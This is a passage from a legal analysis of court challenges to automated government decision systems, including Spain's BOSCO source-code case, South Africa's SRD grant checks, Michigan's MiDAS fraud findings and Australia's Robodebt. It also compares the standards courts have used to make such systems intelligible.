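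The starting date has become less clear. Under the original Act, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June 2026 that Parliament had approved amendments to simplify the law, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval two weeks later. The amendments postpone the main duties for the high-risk uses on the list to December 2027. They do not appear to change Article 86's date, so formally it should already be in force. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk seem to be among those postponed, and an authority could argue that nobody can use the right until those provisions apply. A court will probably have to settle this if someone makes a request before then.

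### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate bill called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would then say that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. The conditions would be much the same as now, but the wording would move away from the prohibition in principle that the CJEU found in *SCHUFA*. The amendment would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. CK's phone operator could then argue that it needed an automated credit check, even though an employee could have reviewed her application in a few minutes.

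Member states resisted part of this. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still dealt with the contract exception in its preamble. In Parliament, two committees' joint draft report largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

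The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks between the institutions could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position. The changes were still a proposal in mid-November, so the CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 still applies.

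The bill could also weaken Article 15. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might accuse a worker of such abuse for seeking evidence for a dispute about pay or dismissal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Workers, including Uber drivers, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

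## Access to source code in Spain and Colombia

People who want the program behind a decision, and not just an explanation of the result, can try a freedom of information request. The Spanish foundation Civio filed one for the source code of BOSCO, the software that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Civio won in 2025, after seven years.

### How BOSCO decides

Spain's *bono social* is an electricity discount meant to protect households that struggle to pay for power. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment in which Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio, describes a discount of 35 percent for vulnerable consumers and 50 percent for severely vulnerable ones. Applicants generally qualify if their income is below a limit that depends on household size, and circumstances such as a disability can raise the limit. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension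 qualify whatever their income.

People apply to an electricity company, which enters the household's details in BOSCO. The software checks them against government records and reports that the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be assessed. The company has to follow the result. It cannot see the records, which protects the applicant's privacy, but BOSCO also gives no reasons for a rejection. Rejected applicants can complain to the consumer authorities but have to guess the reason.

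Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) recounts that in 2018 Civio and Spain's market regulator built their own program to help people check whether they qualified. According to the Italian university LUMSA, the two programs did not always give the same results. A mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one or why.

Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million people were getting the discount, far fewer than the 2.5 million the government had expected or the 5.5 million who might qualify. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reported half a million refusals. Nobody outside the government could say how many of those refusals were BOSCO's mistakes, and Civio also blamed the complicated application process for the low number of recipients.

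### What Civio learned without the code

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the system's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal. Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The council thought the ministry had offered little argument for its security claims, but accepted that copyright protected the code.

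The ministry then supplied two documents. One described what the program does and how, and the other listed types of applicant and how the program should respond to each. Civio used them to show that BOSCO contained errors, which it reported to the government. Civio later told the courts that the program had refused widows the discount and had asked large families for a form of consent that the regulations did not require.

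These were mistakes in the design, so Civio could find them by comparing the documents with the law. The documents describe the program the ministry meant to build, so they could not reveal where a programmer had failed to follow the design. Such mistakes show up only in the code or in the program's results.

Civio therefore sued for the code. A central administrative court dismissed the claim at first instance in December 2021. It reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, that the two documents already showed how it worked, and that anyone refused the discount could challenge the decision under the published rules. It also added a new ground for secrecy, which Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) describes as danger to public security and national defence.

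The Audiencia Nacional, a higher court with nationwide jurisdiction, upheld that ruling in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay costs. It relied on a report by the official whose unit ran BOSCO. He warned that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach personal data, including whether an applicant was a victim of gender-based violence. He said they might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

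### Copyright in a program that the state wrote

The Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings on 11 September 2025. Spain's transparency statute lists interests that can justify withholding information, including intellectual property and public security. But an authority may withhold information on these grounds only where doing so is justified and proportionate in the particular case, and it must consider whether a stronger public or private interest favours access. The court reads these exceptions narrowly because it treats access to public information as a constitutional right, though not one of the fundamental rights that the Spanish constitution specially protects.

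Civio had argued that copyright did not apply at all. Spanish law excludes legal rules and official decisions from copyright, and Civio said that BOSCO's code was in effect the rule applied to each applicant. The court disagreed and classified BOSCO as an ordinary computer program. If Civio had won this point, people could have demanded similar government software without anyone having to weigh copyright against access.

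Even so, the state's copyright did not outweigh the public interest in checking the program. Copyright exists mainly to reward authors and let them recover their investment. This purpose matters much less when an administration writes a program itself, under a legal duty, to carry out a public function rather than to compete in a market. The judges also thought the state could limit any harm by attaching conditions to access, such as a ban on distributing the code or a duty of confidentiality.

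### Why a general security risk was not enough

The security objection was harder for Civio to overcome, because the Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure would increase the risk of an attack. The court could still decide what followed from that finding, and it criticised the Audiencia Nacional for not weighing the risk against the interest in access.

The state's own evidence helped Civio. The national cryptology centre reported that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of "any" application more severe. The court pointed out that if this were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever obtain the code of a government program, and the statute's conditional limit on access would become absolute.

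The judges gave several reasons for thinking the risk manageable. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data. An authority can usually foresee attacks and design its software to withstand them. Outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws early enough to fix them. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. The court also reasoned that if BOSCO was merely an auxiliary tool, as the state had said, the risks were confined to a narrow operation.

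This is a good answer to the general argument for secrecy, but it would not answer a specific one. If an expert identified a weakness in the part of BOSCO that connects to the tax records, disclosing that part could expose a great many people's records, even though the code itself contains no personal data. An authority might reasonably hesitate to describe such a weakness in open court. Closed review by a judge would help, and releasing only the part of the code that decides who qualifies would address much of the security concern. Civio had asked for that part as a fallback, but the court did not need to consider the request because it granted access to all of the code.

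### The multiplier effect

If a program misapplies the rules on widows' pensions, it refuses every widow affected until someone corrects the error. The court called this a "multiplier effect" and treated it as a reason to grant access. If a single faulty rule had caused only 1% of the half million refusals, it would have denied 5,000 people the discount.

The court connected this with the lack of reasons in the refusal letters. If the letters had explained each result, some widows would probably have noticed the mistake and complained. Since the letters gave no reasons, an outsider who reads the program may be the only person able to find the error, and can do so for everyone at once. The court added that Spain had no independent authority checking that such programs worked properly.

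The first-instance court thought it was enough that people could challenge a refusal by proving that they met the published requirements. Such a challenge might correct one decision, but the program would keep making the same mistake for people who did not complain. The Tribunal Supremo concluded that a functional explanation of BOSCO was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the law. It distinguished access to the code from the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, which does not by itself require an authority to hand over code.

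### What the judgment left open

The court was more cautious than Civio, which announced that the ruling now applied to any public program that affects citizens. The court held that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. It based its decision on several features of BOSCO, which decides automatically, gives no reasons and controls a benefit for people at risk of energy poverty. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, also places the ruling in the context of social rights and vulnerability. An authority could argue that the ruling does not extend to a program with lower stakes, such as one that allocates parking permits.

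The court did not decide what happens when a private company owns the software. Its copyright argument depended largely on the state having written BOSCO, and a supplier that sells the same program to several governments stands to lose more from disclosure. The court also did not rule on software that selects people for inspection, where the state could argue that disclosure would help people avoid being selected. BOSCO's criteria were already public in the regulations, so disclosing its code was unlikely to reveal any secret ones.

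The court also did not decide whether BOSCO was lawful or whether any particular refusal was wrong, though the code might give a widow evidence for her own challenge.

The final order also does not specify which version of BOSCO's source code it covers. Civio had requested the one in use in 2018, which would show how the program treated people who applied then. The current version would show whether it still makes mistakes. The order sets no deadline and does not mention the conditions on access that the court had suggested, so the ministry and Civio could disagree about the timing and terms of access.

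### A ruling without the code

Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, and the ministry does not appear to have handed it over by early December 2026. *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio's page of documents from the case, includes the two that the ministry supplied in 2019 but no source code. The known errors were therefore all found earlier in the dispute, without the code, and nobody outside the government can say whether the code contains more.

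It is also too early to say how much the judgment helps other requesters. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reported in August that Civio was preparing new requests, and that its priorities included software used in social security and public employment services. A €25,000 grant will help Civio record which authorities are not complying and what arguments they use, and choose two or three cases to take to court. By 2024 the transparency council had become more receptive to requests for access to algorithms, and it withdrew from the BOSCO appeal instead of defending its own decision.

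Because Civio used freedom of information law, it did not have to find a rejected applicant willing to sue. But the process took seven years, and the Tribunal Supremo left each side to pay its own costs, whereas the Idaho court had awarded the care recipients their lawyers' fees. Few rejected applicants could afford to do the same to get an electricity discount.

### Colombia's CoronApp ruling

Colombia's Constitutional Court reached a similar result seven months earlier, in a case about CoronApp, a health app developed for the government during the pandemic. Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía had asked for the app's source code, and the authorities had refused. He brought a *tutela*, an action to protect fundamental rights, against the national digital agency, the national health institute and the health ministry.

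A three-judge chamber of the Corte Constitucional ruled on the case in *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025). A 2014 statute requires an authority that withholds information to prove the harm that disclosure would cause. The court held that the authorities had not done so, and that they had violated the right of access to information and prevented Upegui and the public from scrutinising the app properly. According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Algorithmic transparency*, the judges also found that disclosure would not compromise security or users' personal data.

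The Spanish judges accepted that disclosing the code increased the risk of harm but held that the public interest in access outweighed it. The Colombian state lost because it had not proved that disclosure would cause harm, so an authority with better evidence might win there. Under either approach, an authority cannot withhold code just because publishing any code carries some risk.

The Corte Constitucional also set out a principle of maximum disclosure for automated decision systems run by public bodies. An authority must release enough information for the public to examine how a system performs, and must look for the measure that gives the most access without disproportionately harming other rights. Because this principle covers more than source code, it could support a request for error rates or test results when nobody can interpret the system itself.

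The court had also called for general standards, which Colombia's inspector general and ombudsman issued in September 2025 as *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado*. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, public bodies must publish information about the algorithmic systems they use and answer questions about source code by supplying either the code or an explanation of it. Letting public bodies choose could weaken the ruling considerably, because an authority with something to hide will prefer to give an explanation. The Spanish court had rejected an explanation as a substitute for BOSCO's code.

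According to the builders' association Camacol, Colombia's Constitutional Court in 2026 struck down the part of a statute on opinion polls that required disclosure of the code needed to replicate how a household survey chose its sample. Because the case concerned polling rather than decisions by the state, it does not directly limit the CoronApp ruling.

### What source code can prove

Source code is especially useful for a program like BOSCO because people wrote both the law and the program, and an expert can compare them line by line. The regulations say, for example, that someone on the minimum pension qualifies whether the pension is for retirement or for permanent disability. Suppose the program contained this line:

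`if pension_type == "retirement" and pension == minimum: approve`

A reader of the code can see that disability pensions are missing. Unless another part of the program covers them, this settles the dispute about how BOSCO treats these applicants. Testing from outside would find the mistake only if someone tried the case of a disabled pensioner whose income was too high to qualify in another way. If a program considers 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, more than a million combinations are possible, and a tester could easily miss the one that fails.

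Even here, reading the code leaves some questions open. Someone must confirm that the released version is the one the ministry runs. Even if the program is correct, an applicant can lose the discount because the tax records are out of date or a company employee mistyped her income. Where the regulations are ambiguous, the code shows which interpretation the programmers chose, but a court has to decide whether that interpretation was right. Civio would need records of past decisions to find out how many people an error affected.

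The source code of a learned model usually doesn't show how much each factor affects the result, because the weights are usually in a separate file. The line that calculates a simple risk score is the same whether being a widow adds nothing to the score or doubles it. An expert who also had the weights could understand a small model like the French welfare agency's, but probably not a large neural network. Facial recognition software raised the same difficulty in the American criminal cases, and disclosing the weights of frontier models raises further problems.

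Experts also have less to compare a learned model with. The Tribunal Supremo granted Civio access so that it could check BOSCO against the regulations that set out who should get the discount, but no regulation specifies how many points a part-time job should add to a fraud score. An expert could establish that it adds five, but to judge whether five is justified, they would need to know how often people with part-time jobs had committed fraud and how the agency chose the cases used to train the model.

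## Simple benefit systems challenged in South Africa, Michigan and Australia

Civio had to fight for BOSCO's code because nobody outside the Spanish government could check exactly what the program did. The benefit software that courts dealt with in South Africa, Michigan and Australia was much simpler and can be explained in a few sentences, but it still refused money to people who were entitled to it or reclaimed it from them.

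### South Africa's bank and database checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without work. It now pays R370 a month, roughly 20 US dollars, and people qualify if their income is no more than R624 a month. They have to apply online, and software then runs two checks:

- It searches government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of another income.
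- It finds out from the applicant's bank how much money went into their account that month, and refuses the grant if the total is over R624.

If the checks disagree, the bank check prevails.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, struck down both checks at first instance. He did not need an expert to explain the software, because both sides agreed that the databases were out of date. People stayed on them after losing a job or finishing a course, so the software refused them. The government thought applicants should correct their own entries, which the judge called absurd because the databases belong to the government.

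The bank check used current data but wrongly counted every deposit as income. Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The government could give her an accurate counterfactual explanation, that she would have qualified with R76 less in her account. She would understand the decision, but it would still be wrong because the R700 was not income. Twala held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" covers only regular payments that the person has a legal right to.

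He also found no good reason to make people apply online when applicants for other grants could go to an office. The government had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a smartphone from a relative or their chief. The judge added the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the regulation.

The judge based the ruling on the constitutional rights to social security and equality. He did not object to automation itself, and he let the online system continue alongside the offices. But he went further than he needed to in finding that the government intended the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. His main evidence was that the government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for only 10.5 million. A higher court could doubt this motive and still find the checks unreasonable because they refused eligible people. Winchester (2025),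 in *Where social and economic justice meet*, welcomes the ruling for putting human rights ahead of the budget.

### Appeals that repeated the error

A refused applicant could appeal online but could not submit any new evidence. The woman in the example could not send her brother's message explaining what the R700 was for. The tribunal would look at the same application and bank data, so it would reach the same result.

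The government conceded in the High Court that this appeal was too narrow, and Twala changed the regulation to allow new evidence. But the right to send evidence is useful only if somebody considers it. When the government challenged the ruling in the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, its lawyer said that refused applicants could update the relevant database, and that the tribunal checked the information from these databases (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This may help someone with an outdated tax record, but it doesn't help someone who needs to explain why a brother sent money, because no database records that.

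Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the campaign groups, told the court that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99 percent fail. He also cited estimates that the databases wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants. If the true figure is anywhere near that, weak appeals are unlikely to explain so many failures, and the appeals process probably repeats the original mistakes. The estimates are uncertain, and one in the High Court papers dates from 2021, when the eligibility rules were different.

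The government's best argument was the scale of the system. About 15 million people are on it, and the government's lawyer warned that replacing the software with human decision-makers would cause "administrative paralysis", according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. Spending only five minutes on each of a million appeals would take more than 500 full-time staff. But better checks would lead to fewer appeals, and staff could concentrate on cases where the applicant offers an explanation for a deposit. Brickhill replied that in-person applications would only be an extra option for the minority who cannot apply online.

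The judges seemed sceptical of the online-only rule. One asked why staff could not help people too poor to buy a phone. The government pointed to self-service kiosks in its offices, but Brickhill said these were only a pilot at some offices.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which took part as a friend of the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support needs intelligible reasons specific to the person. If the court agrees, it will set a standard of intelligibility, which the High Court did not do. The standard would help people refused because of an outdated record, since they would learn which database to correct. It would do little to change the rule that treats a gift as income.

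The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so about 8 million people receive the grant under rules that a judge has found unconstitutional. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and put off its plan for a permanent replacement until the court decides.

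### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's software accused people of fraud as well as taking their money. From October 2013 to August 2015, a program called MiDAS decided on its own whether people had lied to get unemployment benefits. It searched six years of old records as well as current claims, and worked in three steps:

1. It flagged a claim if an employer's records differed from what the person had reported, or if the person seemed to have had income while on benefits.
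2. It sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.
3. It found fraud if the person did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers to the second question, including "I needed the money".

A person who answered "no" to the first question could still be found guilty, because the program ignored that answer. The listed reasons did not include having met the requirements. The questionnaire did not mention fraud, and MiDAS often posted it to an online account that the person had stopped using years before.

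Part of the flagging relied on averaging earnings over a quarter. In her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), Judge Alice Batchelder gives the example of Mary Doe, who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would divide the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and treat her as if she had also earned $100 a week in January. If the program later judged $400 of her benefits fraudulent, she would have to repay the $400 plus a penalty of four times that amount. With four years' interest, she would owe $3,232.

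The state's evidence linked MiDAS to 67,740 findings of fraud. Michigan's Auditor General reportedly reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. Batchelder notes that others have since questioned this figure, and it would be unsafe to apply it to all 67,740 findings. The claimants argued that at least half of them, or about 34,000, were wrong.

MiDAS used simple logic, but the people accused of fraud could not see it. The notices did not give the facts behind a finding, and most people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended, according to the lawsuit. Patti Cahoo found a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. People who appealed went to their hearings without the agency's information because the agency kept no paper copies and they had no access to MiDAS. When some of the judges hearing appeals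 objected that the agency was sending them its reasons privately, the agency took those judges off fraud cases.

### Who can be made to pay

The federal labor department reported in November 2015 that MiDAS's practices broke federal law. By then, many people had lost wages or tax refunds, and an order to stop using the software would not have made up for their losses. But American law makes it hard to obtain damages. The Constitution largely protects states from such claims in federal court, so claimants usually sue officials personally. Those officials have qualified immunity unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known of it.

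Cahoo and four others sued the agency's officials and the companies that had helped build MiDAS. In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, refused the officials immunity from the procedural due process claim. The officials had argued that no earlier case concerned a computer system like this, and that MiDAS had made the false findings. Judge Clay (2019), in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, answered that "MiDAS did not create itself", and that the officials had run it and enforced its findings. He thought officials could otherwise avoid liability for unconstitutional conduct just by using new technology. But the court dismissed the equal protection claim because MiDAS had mistreated everyone in the same way.

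The 2019 ruling came before the two sides had exchanged evidence, so the court had to assume that the allegations were true. By June 2023, only four claimants and two officials were left in this part of the case. The evidence now showed that none of the four had been receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. The state had taken money from them months or years later, after sending notices and allowing time to appeal. Sutton and one other judge held that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate, so they gave the two officials immunity.

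Sutton agreed that a computer program should not decide whether people intended to commit fraud. But he wrote that "technology has nothing to do with it", because he would have reached the same result if staff had made the findings. His reasoning gave the claimants no extra claim because software was used, which is consistent with the 2019 ruling, in which officials got no extra protection for using it. Batchelder would have let a jury decide, since the notices often failed to reach people and a right to appeal is of little use to someone who does not know about it.

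Other claimants did better by suing the agency itself in state court under Michigan's constitution. In July 2022, Justice Cavanagh wrote for the majority of the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, holding that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the task of enforcing the right or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the court also held that the state's general immunity from lawsuits is no defence to such claims.

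The four-to-three decision allowed about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). It binds only Michigan's courts. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts it with a US Supreme Court decision from the same summer that almost ruled out similar claims under the federal Constitution.

*Bauserman* is the more useful precedent for cases about software because a claimant who sues the agency can hold it responsible for the whole system. A claimant who sues an official must show what that person did, which is difficult when several teams and contractors designed the system. Damages also give the agency a financial reason to test its software before using it, though the incentive was modest in this case. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, but according to Batchelder, the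 agency's operating fund had grown by $152 million while it used MiDAS.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia used averaging on a much larger scale, in a scheme known there as Robodebt. From 2015 its welfare agency compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the agency spread the annual income evenly over the year and recalculated their benefits.

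The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight (two weeks). Suppose Mia is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the tax year. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight while Mia was unemployed | Actual income | Averaged income |
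|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Correct benefit | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging gives Mia a debt of A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The agency often added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

Mia could follow every line of this calculation, but the agency had in effect shifted the burden of proof to her. To disprove the debt, she would need payslips or bank statements perhaps five years old. If the agency had been required to prove the debt, it would have needed the same documents, and collecting them would have removed most of the savings from automation.

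### Amato and the settlements

Australia's government had several chances to defend averaging before a judge but took none. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few people heard of such rulings because the tribunal did not publish them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency reduced it to zero, leaving little for the court to decide.

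The agency claimed that Deanna Amato owed about A$2,750 and took her tax refund of about A$1,700. After she sued, it obtained her actual pay records and found that she owed A$1.48. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared that the agency had not validly demanded the debt, because averaged income could not establish that she owed it. The court also ordered the government to pay interest on the refund it had taken.

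These were consent orders, which a court makes after both sides agree to them. They settled Amato's own case, and the government had announced eight days earlier that it would stop relying on averaging alone. But no judge had written a judgment explaining why the scheme was wrong after hearing the government defend it, so the orders were a weak precedent for challenges to other programs.

A class action followed, and the government settled it in November 2020 on the day the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay A$112 million, on top of refunding or cancelling debts, without admitting liability. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and called the scheme "a shameful chapter". He had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, not whether the government owed these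 people a duty of care.

Settling was reasonable for the claimants, because Murphy saw serious difficulties in their negligence claim and a trial might have left them with only their refunds. But they settled before seeing important evidence. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Claimants then sought to reopen the settlement and accuse officials of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof of deliberate or reckless abuse of power. In September 2025 the government again avoided a contested trial by agreeing to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

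## Which standards of intelligibility could be enforced

The Australian government settled rather than defend Robodebt, so no judge there had to decide what the welfare agency should have been able to show about its calculations. Courts elsewhere did decide such questions, and their requirements differed widely. The table compares eight standards. Dun & Bradstreet and Uber are private companies, but the GDPR also binds public bodies.

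| Standard | Leading case | What the authority or company had to produce | How a judge could tell whether it had complied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | *Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | A list of cautions in any presentence report with COMPAS scores | Read the report, though this does not show whether the cautions affected the sentence | Loomis's sentence stood, and judges could keep using the scores |
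| Source code | BOSCO, Spain, 2025 | The program's code | Compare the released code with the version in use | The ministry does not appear to have released it by early December 2026 |
| Published assumptions | AERIUS, Netherlands, 2017 | The choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations, without waiting for a request | Pick a disputed figure and look for its basis in the published documents | The court found gaps, then narrowed the duty in 2018 |
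| Reasons in the individual case | *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho, 2012–2016 | A notice saying why this person's budget had fallen | Read the notice and ask whether the person could answer it | The court rejected two drafts and barred cuts in the meantime |
| Counterfactual explanation | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU, 2025 | Possibly a statement of how different data would have changed the score | Run the altered data through the system | The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough |
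| Proof of reliability | *Ewert*, Canada, 2018 | Research on whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners | Check that the research exists and covers these tools and these prisoners | The court did not order the prison service to stop using the tools, and compliance has been slow |
| Ban on self-learning systems | *Ligue des droits humains*, EU, 2022 | Screening criteria that change only with human review | Compare successive versions and check who approved each change | Passenger screening continued on a narrower reading of the law |
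| Human review | Uber, Amsterdam, 2023 | Evidence that a person really considered the decision | Look at the time spent on each case, the reviewer's powers and how often they overrode the software | The court treated the deactivations as automated and held that drivers were entitled to an explanation |

### What made a standard work

A standard is easiest to enforce when a judge can see a failure without understanding the system, and when the authority loses something until it corrects that failure. The duty to give individual reasons best met both conditions. The Idaho judge could reject a notice by reading it alone, and the state could not cut budgets until it wrote a better one. Florida also fixed its Medicaid letters after a court ordered it to.

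But a clear letter can still be false, as Tennessee's were. To catch this, a judge needs a record of what the program did.

Warnings are just as easy to check, but they don't have to affect the judge's decision. Whoever writes the report can comply by adding a page, and the judge can then pass the same sentence as before.

Requiring proof of reliability has had little effect in Canada, largely because the court only declared a breach. The Idaho court, by contrast, ordered regular testing of the budget tool. Admittedly, a judge will find it harder to tell whether a study is any good than whether one exists.

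A judge can easily check whether an authority has handed over source code, but usually needs an expert to explain what the code shows. Meanwhile, the authority can keep using the program. The Tribunal Supremo set no deadline for releasing BOSCO's code. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* concludes that releasing the protected code of predictive models "will not usually be necessary for meaningful transparency". The paper puts more weight on records of what a government wanted an algorithm to do and how it validated the result. This approach is sensible for a predictive model, but less so for a program like BOSCO that applies written rules.

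Some countries avoid the dispute about code. *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) is a chapter in which national experts discuss a fictional refusal of a licence to run a newspaper kiosk. It reports that an Austrian authority would have to state the factors behind the refusal but would not have to disclose the code. In Estonia, the code of public AI systems is already online, so the applicant could look it up.

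Published assumptions are useful to anyone who can afford an expert. An organised conservation group opposed the Dutch farm permits, but a person who has lost a benefit will rarely be able to examine 190 factsheets.

The other three standards are harder to assess. None of the courts that set limits on self-learning systems checked whether a particular program had breached them, so nobody knows how they would treat a model that its owner retrains once a year. A counterfactual explanation is easy to test only if the owner has kept the version of the model that made the decision. Human review is hard to judge from a single file, because a signature looks the same whether the official spent an hour or ten seconds on the file. It is much easier to judge from figures for thousands of files, so a court that wants real review should ask for them.

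### When the authority has to justify the result

A judge can avoid many of these difficulties by putting the burden of proof on the authority and refusing to uphold decisions it cannot justify. Putting the burden on the person challenging the decision makes little sense when that person cannot obtain the evidence. The Italian teachers won this way although nobody found the fault in the program, and the Dutch State lost the SyRI case after giving the court no verifiable information about its model. Loomis, by contrast, had to prove that his sentence rested on something improper, and Ewert's constitutional claim failed because the prison service had never done the research needed to support it.

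Austrian administrative courts work this way. In *Case 3*, Zußner (2026) applies Austrian law to the fictional teacher whom a program sent to a distant school. Even if a valid statute authorises the program, the court must examine the case afresh and give its own reasons rather than simply adopt the program's result. If it cannot explain why the teacher did worse than lower-ranked colleagues, it must declare the decision unlawful and replace it with its own.

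A Chinese ruling shows that the principle does not depend on software. As Zußner and Wang recount, a city bureau refused a licence to sell liquefied petroleum gas, stressing how dangerous the gas was. In 2021 the Zhejiang Provincial High Court ruled against the bureau because it had submitted no evidence that the applicant failed to meet the legal conditions.

The burden of proof constrains an authority much less if it can invent its reasons later. Dutch municipalities can defend a computer's valuation by hiring a valuer to write a new report. According to the same chapter, courts in China and probably the EU's Court of Justice would refuse reasons first given after the decision. Refusing them is the better rule for opaque software, because a competent official can usually think of a plausible reason for whatever the program produced.

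Several cases count against relying on the burden of proof alone. In Idaho, the claimants found the faults themselves, which gave the judge grounds to order improvements. The SyRI ruling stopped the system but left open whether it discriminated. A court that refuses to uphold an unexplained system may stop it sooner, but the public learns less about what went wrong.

Leaving the burden of proof with the claimant can also be reasonable. The chapter by Zußner, Wang and others describes Estonian complaints about automated decisions on forestry. In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court, a trial court, found that the software only checked notices against the rules and passed problematic ones to an official. The complainants would have won if they had shown that the software failed to pass on a case that needed an official, but they did not show this. The program had a narrow task that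 the court could understand, so there was less reason to presume a mistake.

According to Zußner's chapter, seven months later the same court considered an authority's use of an algorithm to assign pupils to schools. It held that the authority was responsible for the parameters it gave the algorithm. If the authority set the program to spread pupils evenly among schools when it should have put the children first, the result was wrong however well the program ran.

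A US court did not need a standard of intelligibility to decide a case about cancelled humanities grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. An employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He testified that he had not defined "DEI" for ChatGPT and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, the Miami Herald reported. He could therefore hardly have justified its individual selections. But in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal trial court ruled against the government because the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and DOGE had no statutory authority to make them (McMahon, 2026). These grounds would have applied even if the employee had picked the grants by hand.

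The burden of proof seems most useful when the parties dispute facts that the authority is best placed to know, such as why one person's payment fell. It helps much less when the authority can explain its software but has misunderstood the law, as the South African High Court found in the case about bank deposits.

### Stewart's survey of 168 cases

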